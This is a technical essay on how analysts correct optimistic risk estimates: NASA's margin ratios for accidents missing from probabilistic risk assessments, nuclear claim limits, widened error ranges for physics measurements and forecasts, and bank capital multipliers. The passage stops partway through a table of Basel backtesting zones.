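Reliability calculations for buildings leave out gross human error. Calculations for rockets and nuclear reactors similarly leave out accidents that analysts haven't thought of. Researchers working for NASA have proposed a correction factor for these unforeseen accidents, based on past accidents. Nuclear regulators and standards bodies also use claim limits, which are the lowest failure probabilities they will accept, even if the calculated probability is lower.

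### How a PRA reaches its total

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with a list of events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or an engine fault. Analysts then trace how each event could lead to disaster, depending on which safeguards work (Everett and Dezfuli, 2018, *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*). They break each failure down into smaller ones until they reach parts for which they have data.

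Suppose a cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and the operators fail to start a spare one time in 10. The annual probability of this accident is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in a million

The analysts do the same for every other scenario and add up the results. A missing scenario counts as zero, so omissions always lower the total. If the scenarios they included total 1 in 50,000 and the ones they missed total 1 in 12,500, the true probability is 1 in 10,000, five times their figure. Analysts usually report a range around their total, but it covers only the uncertainty about the failures in their model. Everett and Dezfuli think such ranges are seldom realistic.

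The missing scenarios often involve organisational problems or unexpected interactions between parts of a system. In the Challenger disaster of 1986, hot gas escaped past a rubber seal in one of the Space Shuttle's boosters and ruptured the external fuel tank. In 2003 Columbia broke up because foam from the tank had punctured its wing. Before the accidents, engineers knew that cold could make the seals fail and that foam could damage the Shuttle, but they underestimated both dangers. NASA's term "unknown and underappreciated risk" covers both underestimated dangers like these and accidents nobody has imagined. Tests of separate parts tend not to reveal these problems, and tests of a whole spacecraft in flight conditions cost too much to repeat often.

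### Evidence from rockets and reactors

In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (2016), Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett estimated how much of a new system's risk a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) typically misses. They observed that NASA already required reserves for cost, schedule and mass but not for accident probability.

Benjamin and colleagues' most detailed evidence concerns the Shuttle. Another NASA team had used a PRA model built after the Columbia accident to recalculate the risk of losing the crew at every earlier launch, given the Shuttle's design at the time. For the first flight, in 1981, the recalculated risk was 1 in 12. Benjamin's team then estimated what a detailed PRA would have shown if neither the Challenger nor the Columbia accident had happened. They replaced the probabilities of booster failure and debris damage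 with the much lower present-day values, which reduced the first-flight risk to 1 in 42. Just before the Challenger accident, on the 25th flight, the recalculated risk was about five times what such a PRA would have shown, and before the 87th flight it was about three times.

The launch vehicle records cover 19 systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Fifteen of these had flown at least five times by 1999, and 21 of the 75 launches that were among their first five failed (28%). The failure rate over all launches of the 19 systems was 7%, a quarter of the early rate.

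Benjamin and colleagues looked more closely at three rocket families, measuring the failure rate by how many launches it took to produce ten failures. The American Atlas had its first ten failures in 19 flights, a rate of 53%. They put the initial risk from all causes at about three times the known risk for Atlas and ten times for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers had developed under extreme time pressure. For the American Delta, the two risks were about equal. Its designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

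In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full and detailed probabilistic risk assessment, put the probability of a core melt in an American commercial nuclear reactor at 1 in 20,000 per year. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had operated for 15,080 reactor-years and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

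Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk. The 1975 study had not considered the inadequate control-room instruments that contributed to Three Mile Island, and PRAs did not then cover operator actions like those at Chernobyl. Known risks therefore caused one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. This supports the idea that the study was accurate about the scenarios it included, although one accident is weak evidence.

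The researchers also used data on how equipment becomes more reliable with experience. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate for hydro-mechanical devices and up to 6 times for US Army systems such as helicopters and missiles. They attributed a factor of 2 in each ratio to better technology, leaving factors of up to 6 and 3 for unforeseen problems. They also cited a method for estimating human error in which a constant shortage of time makes mistakes five times as likely.

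### The table of margin ratios

They used this evidence to derive margin ratios for new systems. The margin ratio is the unknown and underappreciated risk divided by the known risk. Adding 1 to this ratio gives the correction factor for the PRA's total, so a margin ratio of 4 means multiplying that total by 5.

| Margin ratio | Correction factor | Conditions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | At least 125 flights or operating cycles of the same or an equivalent system, and signs that the risk has levelled off | Shuttle, Atlas, Delta, Soyuz and Molniya after 125 flights |
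| About 1 | About 2 | Mild time pressure at most; safety ahead of cost and schedule; inclusive management; no significantly new technology | Delta, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | About 3 | At least moderate time pressure; cost and schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology | Atlas, first 75 flights |
| About 2 | About 3 | Significant time pressure and new technology, but safety ahead of cost and schedule, and inclusive management | Shuttle, first 75 flights, if it had had the post-Columbia improvements |
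| About 4 | About 5 | Significant time pressure; cost or schedule at least equal to safety; fairly hierarchical management; new technology | Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | Up to 10 | Extreme time pressure; cost or schedule well ahead of safety; highly hierarchical management; technology well beyond existing knowledge | Soyuz and Molniya, first 75 flights |

"New technology" here includes combining existing technologies in new ways, scaling a design beyond what engineers understand, and linking parts so tightly that a fault in one quickly affects others. Benjamin and colleagues consider a ratio of 4 typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience.

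In its *System Safety Handbook*, NASA (2014) shows how to apply the table. The agency first decides the highest total risk it will tolerate on the first flight. If that limit is 1 in 100 and the margin ratio is 4, the contractor's PRA must show a risk of no more than:

1/100 ÷ (1 + 4) = 1 in 500

The remaining 4 in 500 allows for accidents that are not in the PRA. A contractor whose PRA shows 1 in 300 would have to make the design safer or argue for a lower ratio, for instance by relaxing the schedule.

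The allowance shrinks as flights reveal problems and engineers fix them. For the rockets in the study, the total risk halved about every 40 flights. In a NASA example, the first-flight limit is 3% and the correction factor is 5, so the risk calculated in the PRA must initially be no more than 0.6%. The limit on the calculated risk then falls gradually to 0.1% by the 125th flight, when no allowance remains.

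This margin mainly corrects for bias, despite its name. NASA describes it as a best estimate of the missing risk, so some systems that pass the test will still exceed the limit. NASA's cost reserves, by contrast, are meant to be enough 70% of the time.

### Why a ratio and not a fixed amount

The researchers chose a ratio rather than a fixed probability added to every PRA because safety measures often reduce several risks at once. After the Columbia accident, astronauts began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit to look for damage from foam. The photographs could also reveal damage from meteoroids and space debris. If known and unknown risks tend to fall together, their ratio may stay roughly constant.

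But a narrower improvement, such as replacing one faulty valve, may halve the calculated risk without affecting anything outside the PRA. Suppose the PRA gives 1 in 500 and the missing scenarios add 4 in 500. Halving the calculated risk reduces the true total only from 5 in 500 to 4.5 in 500. Multiplying the new PRA result by 5 gives 2.5 in 500, little more than half the true figure. Benjamin and colleagues accept that their argument fails for such narrow fixes, but the table does not adjust for them.

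Leaving scenarios out of the PRA is even worse, because it lowers the corrected total as well as the calculated one. The researchers therefore restrict the ratios to full PRAs whose results are in line with those for similar systems with long operating records. This safeguard is sensible, but it means the table cannot be used for an entirely new kind of system, where the missing risk may well be greatest.

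The correction factor also depends on how someone judges the programme's conditions. The third and fifth rows of the table describe very similar programmes. They differ mainly in whether the time pressure is "at least moderate" or "significant", which moves the factor from 3 to 5. A contractor has little reason to describe its own management as hierarchical or its schedule as rushed, so the agency buying the system should make the judgement, as NASA intends in its handbook.

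One of the handbook's examples seems to use the wrong correction factor. It describes a new spacecraft developed under moderate time pressure, with new technology but with safety ahead of cost. The table suggests a margin ratio of about 2, and therefore a correction factor of about 3, but the example multiplies the known risk by 2. With a known risk of 2%, this gives an initial limit of 4% instead of 6%.

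### How well the evidence supports the ratios

Only the reactor evidence provides a true outcome ratio. The Shuttle figure compares two calculations made with the same model long after the event, and the launch vehicle figures compare early reliability with later reliability. Most of the launch programmes never had a PRA, so nobody knows what one would have shown. An engineer in 1958 might have predicted that half of the early Atlas flights would fail, in which case the correction factor would have been 1.

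The Shuttle ratio depends on an assumption about what analysts would have believed without the accidents, and actual estimates from the time varied widely. In 1982 the consultancy J. H. Wiggins put the risk of losing the crew between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, relying on engineering judgement. A year later R. K. Weatherwax, who made more use of failure data, estimated about 1 in 35. Compared with the later figure of 1 in 12, Wiggins's estimate was too low by a factor of at least 80 and Weatherwax's by a factor of 3.

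NASA's predictions from the 1990s allow a better test. A 1995 PRA put the risk at 1 in 131, and an unpublished 1998 analysis put it at 1 in 234. The handbook lists how much each design change altered the risk. Applying those percentages to the first-flight figure gives a risk of roughly 1 in 43 in 1995 and 1 in 24 in 1998, after a new way of applying foam had increased the debris. The outcome ratios would then be about 3 and 10. These studies covered only part of the Shuttle or did not fully connect its systems, so some of the shortfall came from scenarios the analysts had knowingly left out.

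The hindsight figures may be too high. With the same percentages, they imply more than four lost crews over the Shuttle's 135 flights, but two were lost. Chance could easily explain the difference, but if the true risk was lower than the model's estimate, the correction factor was lower too.

The launch vehicle comparison depends on how the rockets are weighted. Soyuz and Molniya made 1,573 of the 3,665 flights, so their good later record weighs heavily in the long-run rate of 7%, while each rocket counts equally in the early rate. Giving equal weight to each of the 15 systems with at least five flights raises the long-run rate to 12%. The early rate is then 2.3 times the long-run rate instead of 4 times. Part of this change comes from two rockets with only 17 flights between them, and excluding them makes the ratio about 3.

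For individual rockets, the researchers had to judge which early failures came from known risks. They found no unknown risk for Delta at first flight, which implies a margin ratio of 0, but the table cites Delta as evidence for a ratio of 1. According to NASA's handbook, the factor for Atlas appears to be about the same as the Shuttle's, but the table gives 3 for one and 5 for the other. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that other methods have produced higher and lower initial failure rates from the same data.

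The first row of the table is also open to doubt. Columbia was lost on the Shuttle's 113th flight. About 25 flights earlier, the new foam process had increased the total risk by about 80%. Long experience is reassuring only while the system and its operation stay the same. The table requires evidence from "the same or equivalent systems", but the engineers who changed the foam process did not expect the change to make the Shuttle more dangerous.

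The direction of the correction is still clear, because almost every comparison gives a factor above 1. Most factors fall between 2 and 10, but the evidence is too weak to distinguish a factor of 3 from a factor of 5, and NASA says its example is meant to illustrate a way of thinking, not to argue for particular values.

### Counting nuclear accidents

The reactor comparison depends heavily on what counts as an accident. Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima as one accident because a single event started it, but three reactors melted down there.

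| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Frequency per reactor-year | Ratio to the 1975 prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, worldwide to 2012 | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 |
| Melted reactors, worldwide to 2012 | 5 | 15,080 | 1 in 3,000 | 6.6 |
| Accidents, leaving out Chernobyl | 2 | 15,080 | 1 in 7,500 | 2.7 |
| Accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 10 |

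Chernobyl should arguably be left out, since the prediction was for American reactors and Chernobyl's was a very different Soviet design. The researchers calculated the last row themselves and use it to suggest that the factor was originally as high as 10. But the period in that row ends soon after the second accident, and stopping a count just after an accident exaggerates the frequency. A wider definition would also add partial meltdowns, such as the one at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966.

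Even with an agreed definition, three accidents are a small sample. If the 1975 prediction had been right, 15,080 reactor-years would have produced 0.75 accidents on average, and three or more would have occurred about 4% of the time. The prediction was probably too low, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the true accident rate to the predicted rate runs from about 0.8 to 12, which covers nearly every factor in NASA's table.

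Independent estimates since Fukushima have counted accidents differently. Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), in *Global risk of radioactive fallout after major nuclear reactor accidents*, counted Chernobyl and the three Fukushima reactors, but not Three Mile Island, which released little radiation. Four meltdowns in about 14,500 reactor-years is one per 3,600 reactor-years, which they rounded down to one per 5,000. With about 440 reactors operating, that would mean a major accident about every 11 years.

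Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, analysed a much larger set of less serious events as well, and measured severity partly by cost. They found that costly accidents had become less frequent since the 1970s, with a marked drop after Chernobyl, but still estimated a 50% chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island every 10 to 20 years. For 440 reactors, this is between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 13,000 per reactor-year, or about 1.6 to 3 times the 1975 prediction for core melts. The comparison is loose because an accident can be that expensive without melting a core. But including smaller accidents gives researchers far more data and lets them detect whether safety has improved.

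### Calculations that were too pessimistic

Some calculated risks have turned out to be overestimates. In the 1960s, General Electric reportedly put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%. NASA sent seven crews to land, of which six did, and all seven returned safely. The episode helped discourage the agency from using numerical risk estimates until after the Challenger accident.

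In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), studied faults at American reactors between 1969 and 1979 and calculated how likely each had been to lead to severe core damage. Their estimates ranged from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 220 per reactor-year. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without such an accident, when even the lower rate implies about seven. Operators made many improvements after Three Mile Island, so the estimate may have been more accurate for the 1970s. But multiplying it by 5 would have made it far less accurate for the following decades.

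Analysts who lack data often choose cautious figures, which can raise the calculated accident probability by more than omitted scenarios lower it. A fixed correction factor then raises an estimate that is already too high. Everett and Dezfuli propose an alternative that allows for this possibility.

### Estimating the total first

The method takes the outside view by starting with a judgement about the total failure probability, based on experience with similar systems. It then uses the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as evidence to revise that judgement. Mature launch vehicles fail about once in 200 launches, so it would be reasonable to doubt that a new one fails less than once in 500. If its PRA gives 1 in 5,000, the PRA is probably incomplete.

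Once the analyst has a figure for the total, the unknown part follows:

unknown = (total − known) ÷ (1 − known)

The division is needed because a system could have both a known and an unknown cause of failure. In one of their examples, the PRA gives 10% and the total is 30%, so the unknown part is (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about 22%. In practice, all three probabilities are ranges. The analyst must also say how complete the PRA is likely to be. Everett and Dezfuli illustrate this with an average completeness of 30%, with a range around it. That average amounts to a correction factor of about 3.

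The method takes better account of successful operation than a fixed factor does. Fifty successful flights make it less likely that a serious unknown fault remains, so the estimate falls, whereas an ordinary PRA hardly changes. However, the result relies on experts' opinions about the total accident probability and the PRA's completeness. Decades of launches constrain those opinions for rockets, but if a system has no close predecessors, the experts may be as optimistic about the total as they were about the scenarios.

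### What NASA requires

In 2014 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, warned that the actual risk of NASA's new Moon rocket and crew capsule could be significantly higher than the risk calculated by probabilistic risk assessment, especially on early flights. It called for a "healthy margin" between the calculated risk and the minimum safety standard. NASA's safety limits at the time included no rule for treating unknown risks, although managers generally understood that the limits applied to the actual risk.

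NASA now tells its managers to consider the risk that their calculations miss. NASA's *Understanding Risk* (2024), a set of training slides, defines the total risk to an objective as the sum of the risks from individual scenarios plus unknown and underappreciated risk. Dezfuli, Guarro and colleagues (2024), in *NASA Risk Management Handbook*, recommend expressing this unknown and underappreciated risk as a ratio of actual to predicted results. For critical projects with new technology, they say it is necessary to draw inferences about it from past projects. They also list warning signs, such as time pressure and weak oversight of contractors, and refer readers to the 2016 study for guidance on how these affect the size of the risk.

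The ratios are still advice. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022), which bind the agency's staff until April 2027, mark each obligation with "shall" and leave technical guidance to the handbooks. NASA's *Updated Handbook Takes a Comprehensive and Integrated Approach to Risk Management* (2025) says the new handbook is not meant as a rigid set of rules. The 2016 study also describes its table as guidelines and invites readers to use other data and methods where appropriate. A project can write a margin into its own requirements, but its managers have to choose and defend the number. The handbook's main worked example, a mission to put a nuclear reactor on a distant moon or planet, leaves unknown risk out of the calculation "for simplicity".

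### Claim limits in nuclear safety

Multiplying small probabilities can produce figures that nobody could check. If one pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, three independent pumps will all fail once in a billion. But the pumps may share a design fault, a maintenance crew or a room that could flood. If just 1% of one pump's failures have a cause that disables all three, they will fail together once in 100,000 attempts, ten thousand times the rate calculated for independent pumps.

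Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a claim limit for common-cause failures. Its *Safety Assessment Principles* say that the claimed probability of failure for redundant equipment should generally be no lower than 1 in 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best figure that current data and methods can support for a simple system. For complex or novel equipment, the limit may be 1 in 10,000 or even 1 in 1,000. An operator who needs a lower probability must normally provide a second safety system that works differently, because adding another identical pump, for example, would not justify a lower claim.

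Human error raises the same problem. An accident may require an operator to miss an alarm, a colleague to overlook the mistake and a supervisor to skip a check. If each has a probability of 1 in 1,000, multiplying them gives 1 in a billion, which is too low if all three people are tired, badly trained or misled by the same instrument. The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis* (2005) suggests that the combined probability of all the human errors in a scenario should not be below about 1 in 100,000, because analysts can seldom rule out unusual events that they don't normally model, such as an operator having a heart attack. This limit is also a judgement, and analysts can use a different one if they justify it.

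Software has no parts that wear out, and identical copies of a program all fail in the same way when given the same input. For a single nuclear system that relies on software, the international standard IEC 61226 suggests claiming a failure probability no lower than about 1 in 10,000 demands, even if the developers have met the highest quality standards. Much lower probabilities are hard to demonstrate by testing. To be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers would need about 30,000 realistic tests in a row without a failure. For one in a million, they would need three million, and any change to the program could mean starting again.

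A claim limit is a floor, so it affects only the lowest estimates, whereas a multiplier raises all of them in proportion.

| Calculated probability | Multiplied by 5 | With a floor of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 100,000 |

A floor is the better remedy when analysts have reached a tiny number by assuming that failures are independent. In the last row, it raises the estimate a hundredfold, while the multiplier leaves the estimate too small for any amount of operating experience to confirm. A floor also removes the incentive to add more optimistic assumptions once the estimate has reached it. But it does not correct an estimate of 1 in 1,000 that should have been 1 in 200.

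NASA's ratios and claim limits also need different evidence. The ratios are supposed to estimate the actual risk, so past accidents can show that they are wrong. A regulator who refuses to accept a failure probability below 1 in 100,000 is asserting only that nobody has shown the equipment to be more reliable than that, not that it fails that often. Claim limits can therefore be used without a record of outcomes, but they don't measure the true risk.

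Nuclear regulators apply these limits to parts of the calculation, but the analyst still has to list the accidents. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators of several reactors at once. A limit of 1 in 100,000 on the probability of the generators failing together would have helped little. A flood that high was almost certain to disable them, so the risk depended on how often such a flood would come.

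## Widening error ranges that proved too narrow

NASA's ratios and the regulators' claim limits raise estimates that are probably too low. Other estimates are about right on average, but their error ranges are far too narrow. American forecasts of energy use in 1990, for example, were too high about as often as they were too low, so multiplying them all by one factor would not have helped. The forecasters also gave a low and a high figure for each sector of the economy, but the actual figure was often far outside that range. The remedy is to keep the central estimate and multiply the stated uncertainty by a number based on past errors.

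### Counting surprises

To find out whether past ranges were too narrow, an analyst divides each error by the standard deviation the estimator claimed:

normalised error = (true value − estimate) ÷ stated standard deviation

In 1961 the recommended mass of the electron was 0.510976 million electronvolts, with a standard error of 0.000007. By 1990 physicists had a much more precise value, 0.510999. The old figure was wrong by 0.000023, or 3.3 times its stated standard error. If errors follow a normal distribution and the stated uncertainties are correct, about 5% of errors should exceed 2 standard errors in either direction, and 0.3% should exceed 3. One error this large could be bad luck, but many such errors in a long list would mean the stated ranges were too narrow.

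Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) made one of the earliest counts of this kind in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, comparing old values of physical constants with later, much more accurate ones. Large errors were far more common than a normal distribution predicts.

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter extended the method to other measurements and to forecasts. In *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (1994), he paired old measurements from particle and nuclear physics with new ones at least four times as precise, and treated the new values as true. Across three data sets totalling 340 pairs, 15% to 30% of the normalised errors exceeded 2. About 5% exceeded 4, roughly 700 times the rate expected under a normal distribution. He found a similar pattern when laboratories repeated about 200 measurements of uranium in soil around a former weapons plant in Ohio.

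Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, counted surprises on a much larger scale, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by their combined uncertainty, so he did not need the true value. The table gives the share of differences that were more than 2, 3 and 5 times the combined uncertainty.

| Measurements | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 5 |
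|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Medical research | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Seven physical constants | 22% | 14% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 23% | 12% |

The last row comes from exercises in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. Physicists usually know what others have found, and Bailey observed that their measurements agree better when they publish them close together in time. The lower rates for physics may therefore partly reflect a reluctance to publish surprising results.

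Many large errors come from problems that nobody thought to include in the range. For five years, physicists measuring the mass of the Z boson at a collider near Geneva did not know that current leaking from electric railway lines was disturbing their magnets. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for the gravitational constant 50 standard deviations from the accepted one. The institute took eight years to trace the cause to a plausible but wrong assumption about one device. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, attribute most of the uncertainty about this constant to disagreement between experiments.

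Experience does not necessarily make stated error ranges more reliable. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models* (1994), Shlyakhter plotted successive measurements of how long a free neutron survives. The errors shrank over the years, but so did the stated uncertainties, and the ratio of error to stated uncertainty did not improve.

### Population and energy forecasts

Forecasters often give low, central and high figures without stating the probability that the true value lies between the low and the high. Shlyakhter assumed this probability was 68%, which makes half the width of the range one standard deviation. This assumption was generous to the forecasters, because they would look even more overconfident if they had meant a higher probability.

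He tested the United Nations' population projections for 1985, made in the early 1970s, and the US government's energy projections for 1990, made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. Both were much more overconfident than the physical measurements. The curve he fitted to the population errors implies that almost half exceeded 2 standard deviations and a third exceeded 3. The energy projections were slightly worse. Those made three years ahead had smaller errors than those made seven years ahead, but also narrower ranges, so outcomes fell outside the ranges about as often.

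These rates leave out the worst cases. Shlyakhter excluded countries with a normalised error above 10, some of which had unexpected migration or had reported false figures for political reasons. He also dropped about a quarter of the energy forecasts because their errors were too large to blame on uncertain inputs to the forecasting model. With these included, roughly half of the energy forecasts missed by more than 3 standard deviations.

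### Treating the uncertainty as uncertain

Shlyakhter's correction treats a stated standard deviation as an estimate that may itself be wrong. Suppose nine out of ten forecasters state it correctly, and the tenth states a third of the correct value. The share of errors larger than 1 stated standard deviation rises only from 32% to 36%, which few people would notice. But the share larger than 4 rises from 0.006% to 1.8%, almost 300 times as high, and nearly all of these errors come from the tenth forecaster.

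Shlyakhter allows for a continuous range of such mistakes. He assumes that the true standard deviation is never smaller than the stated one, because experts are mostly overconfident. The ratio of the two follows the upper half of a normal distribution centered at 1, and a parameter u sets its spread. If u is 0, every stated uncertainty is correct. If u is 1, the true standard deviation averages 1.8 times the stated one, and if u is 3, it averages 3.4 times.

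Averaging over all these possibilities gives the chance of an error larger than x stated standard deviations. For u of at least 1 and x of at least 3, it is approximately:

e^(−x ÷ (0.7u + 0.6))

This is an exponential tail, which shrinks much more slowly than a normal one. Under a normal distribution, an error above 5 is about 110 times less likely than an error above 4. With u at 1, an error above 5 is about half as likely as one above 4, because the larger an error is, the more likely it is to come from someone who badly understated the uncertainty.

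| Error in stated standard deviations | Normal | Normal, standard deviation 1.5 times as large | u = 1 | u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 0.27% | 4.6% | 10% | 33% |
| Above 4 | 0.006% | 0.8% | 4.6% | 23% |
| Above 5 | 0.00006% | 0.09% | 2.1% | 16% |

A u of about 1 fitted the physical measurements, and about 3 fitted the population and energy forecasts. To correct a new estimate, an analyst chooses u from the most similar set of past errors and widens the range accordingly. For an estimate of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the usual 95% range is 80 to 120. With u at 1 it becomes 62 to 138, and with u at 3 it becomes about 19 to 181. The last range may reflect the real uncertainty, but it is too wide to help much with a decision. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, asks whether scientists should favour safety over precision when they evaluate uncertainties.

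Bailey's data suggest that even the exponential tail is too thin. With u at 1, fewer than 0.05% of errors should exceed 10 standard deviations, but 0.9% of the differences in nuclear physics did, as did 2.9% of those for physical constants. Shlyakhter had removed errors this large as probable blunders, and Bailey points out that other studies finding exponential tails had also excluded some measurements. He found that a distribution whose tail falls as a power of the size of the error fits better.

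Multiplying every standard deviation by the same number can correct the 95% ranges but still leave extreme errors more common than a normal distribution predicts. Physicists would have to multiply their uncertainties by about 1.9 to make 95% ranges correct for differences between particle physics measurements. About 1 in 250 of the differences would still exceed 5.3 of the enlarged standard deviations, compared with about 1 in 9 million under a normal distribution.

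### The Particle Data Group's scale factor

Particle physicists routinely widen some of their ranges by another method, which does not require a record of past errors. The Particle Data Group, an international collaboration, publishes the best available values for the properties of particles. Often several experiments have measured the same property and their results disagree by more than their stated errors allow. The Particle Data Group's *Introduction* (2024) explains how the group increases the error of the average in such cases.

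The group first calculates an average that gives more weight to precise measurements. It divides each measurement's distance from the average by its stated error, squares the results and adds them up. This sum is called chi-squared. With N measurements and accurate errors, it should be about N − 1, so the scale factor is:

S = √(chi-squared ÷ (N − 1))

Suppose three experiments report 98, 100 and 102, each with an error of 1. The average is 100, and chi-squared is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Dividing by 2, one less than the number of experiments, gives 4, and the scale factor S is the square root of that, 2. The error of the average would normally be 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.6. Multiplying by S doubles it, so the published result is 100.0 ± 1.2.

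At least one of the experiments' reported errors is probably too small, but the group does not know which one, so it assumes that all of them are too small by the same factor. If S is 1 or less, the group leaves the average's error unchanged. If S is very large, it may instead make an educated guess at the error or publish no average. The adjustment does not change the central value, and anyone who disagrees with it can undo it by dividing the published error by S.

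The scale factor cannot detect an error that all the experiments share. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. Chi-squared measures disagreement between results, and these results agreed, so it would have given little warning. An outlier may also be the only correct result. The Particle Data Group acknowledges that the main body of the data is sometimes wrong, and considers the choice of which experiments to include more important than the averaging formula. Bailey's method has the same weakness because it also compares measurements with each other, so he describes his rates of large errors as lower bounds.

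### The probability of crossing a distant limit

Wider ranges matter most for safety when the dangerous level is far from the central estimate. Suppose engineers expect the highest flood of the century to reach 6 metres, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the town has a 10-metre wall. Under a normal distribution, the chance of water coming over the wall is about 1 in 32,000. If the standard deviation is really 1.5 metres, the chance is 1 in 260, or 120 times higher, although the expected flood is still 6 metres. With u at 1, the chance is about 1 in 43. For a 7-metre wall, increasing the standard deviation to 1.5 metres raises the chance only from 16% to 25%. An engineer who checked only the central estimate, or only how often low walls overflow, would miss most of the danger.

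Shlyakhter applied his correction to a 1989 projection of sea-level rise by 2050, which he gives as 33 ± 32 centimetres. He calculated that the chance of a rise above 150 centimetres was about 5 in a million with a normal distribution and 1.8% with u at 1, which is 3,400 times higher, and argued that policy should rest on the second number. He seems to have overstated the increase. With that range, 150 centimetres is about 3.7 standard deviations above the projection, so the normal probability is about 1 in 8,000 and the corrected one is 3%, about 230 times higher. That is still enough to turn a risk that a government might ignore into one it would probably plan for.

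### When past errors are a poor guide

There was no record of past errors in sea-level projections, so Shlyakhter borrowed the value of u from physical measurements and called it a lower estimate. With that value, the chance of a rise above 150 centimetres is 3%. If sea-level projections are as overconfident as population forecasts, u should be 3 and the chance is about 13%. The choice of reference class therefore changes the estimate more than fourfold, and only comparing projections with observed sea levels could show which class is right.

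Even a well-matched record covers only the kinds of error that have already happened. Shlyakhter acknowledged that data on past misunderstandings cannot prevent people from misunderstanding a significantly different situation. His method also works least well on the cases he excluded, in which the forecasting model itself was wrong. A catastrophe may well be one of these cases, which are like the accidents missing from a probabilistic risk assessment.

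A default factor also applies equally to good and bad studies. Bailey found much thinner tails when leading national laboratories compared physical standards such as length and mass, so a typical factor would make those ranges too wide. But the tails were thick when the same laboratories measured the chemical content of samples such as fish and sediment, so an analyst cannot safely reduce the factor just because a laboratory has a good reputation.

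The correction widens the range in both directions, even if only one is plausible. With u at 1, the chance that sea level will fall by 2050 increases from 15% to about 27%, a figure few climate scientists would accept. For quantities that cannot be negative, the widened range may extend below zero. Shlyakhter suggested using outside evidence to cut off absurd values, but had no general rule for cases where that evidence is uncertain.

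Widening can also make evidence of harm look weaker. In a study of electricians exposed to electromagnetic fields, the estimated risk of leukaemia was 3.0 times normal, with a 95% range of 1.3 to 7.0. With u at 1, the range becomes about 0.6 to 15, which includes no effect. Shlyakhter found that the results of 31 such studies were spread about as widely as errors in physics, but warned against concluding that the fields were harmless, because some common mistakes in these studies hide a real risk. Widening the range would lead a regulator who requires proof of harm to do less, and one who requires proof of safety to do more.

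Shlyakhter thought it would often be better for experts to widen their own ranges. He recommended that anyone else who applies a default widening factor first calculate the uncertainty by standard methods and then state the factor separately, so that others can remove it.

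## Multipliers on banks' own risk estimates

Shlyakhter wanted experts to widen their own error ranges, but banks have a financial reason to keep theirs narrow. Since the late 1990s, large banks have used their own models to estimate how much they could lose on trading, and the estimate determines how much capital they must hold. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Banks generally want less of it because borrowed money is cheaper. Supervisors therefore multiply each bank's estimate, and raise the multiplier if the bank's losses exceed its original estimate too often.

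AI developers that assess the catastrophic risks of their own models are in a similar position. They know their systems better than outsiders do, and a low estimate makes it easier to release a product. Banks' risk estimates have a much longer record and are tested every trading day.

### The 1996 rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that its members put into law. Many banks told the committee that their own models measured market risk far more accurately than a standard method, and that having to use both would be costly. The committee agreed to let them use their models, with safeguards.

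Each day the bank states its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. To set the capital requirement, the bank converts this into a ten-day loss, typically by multiplying by the square root of 10, then multiplies the result by at least 3. A one-day figure of $100 million becomes $316 million over ten days and a requirement of at least $949 million.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) explains how supervisors check the daily figure. Every quarter they count how many of the last 250 trading days were exceptions, meaning days when the loss was larger than the bank had stated. An accurate model should produce 250 × 1% = 2.5 exceptions on average.

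| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Multiplier needed if results are normally distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 3.00 |
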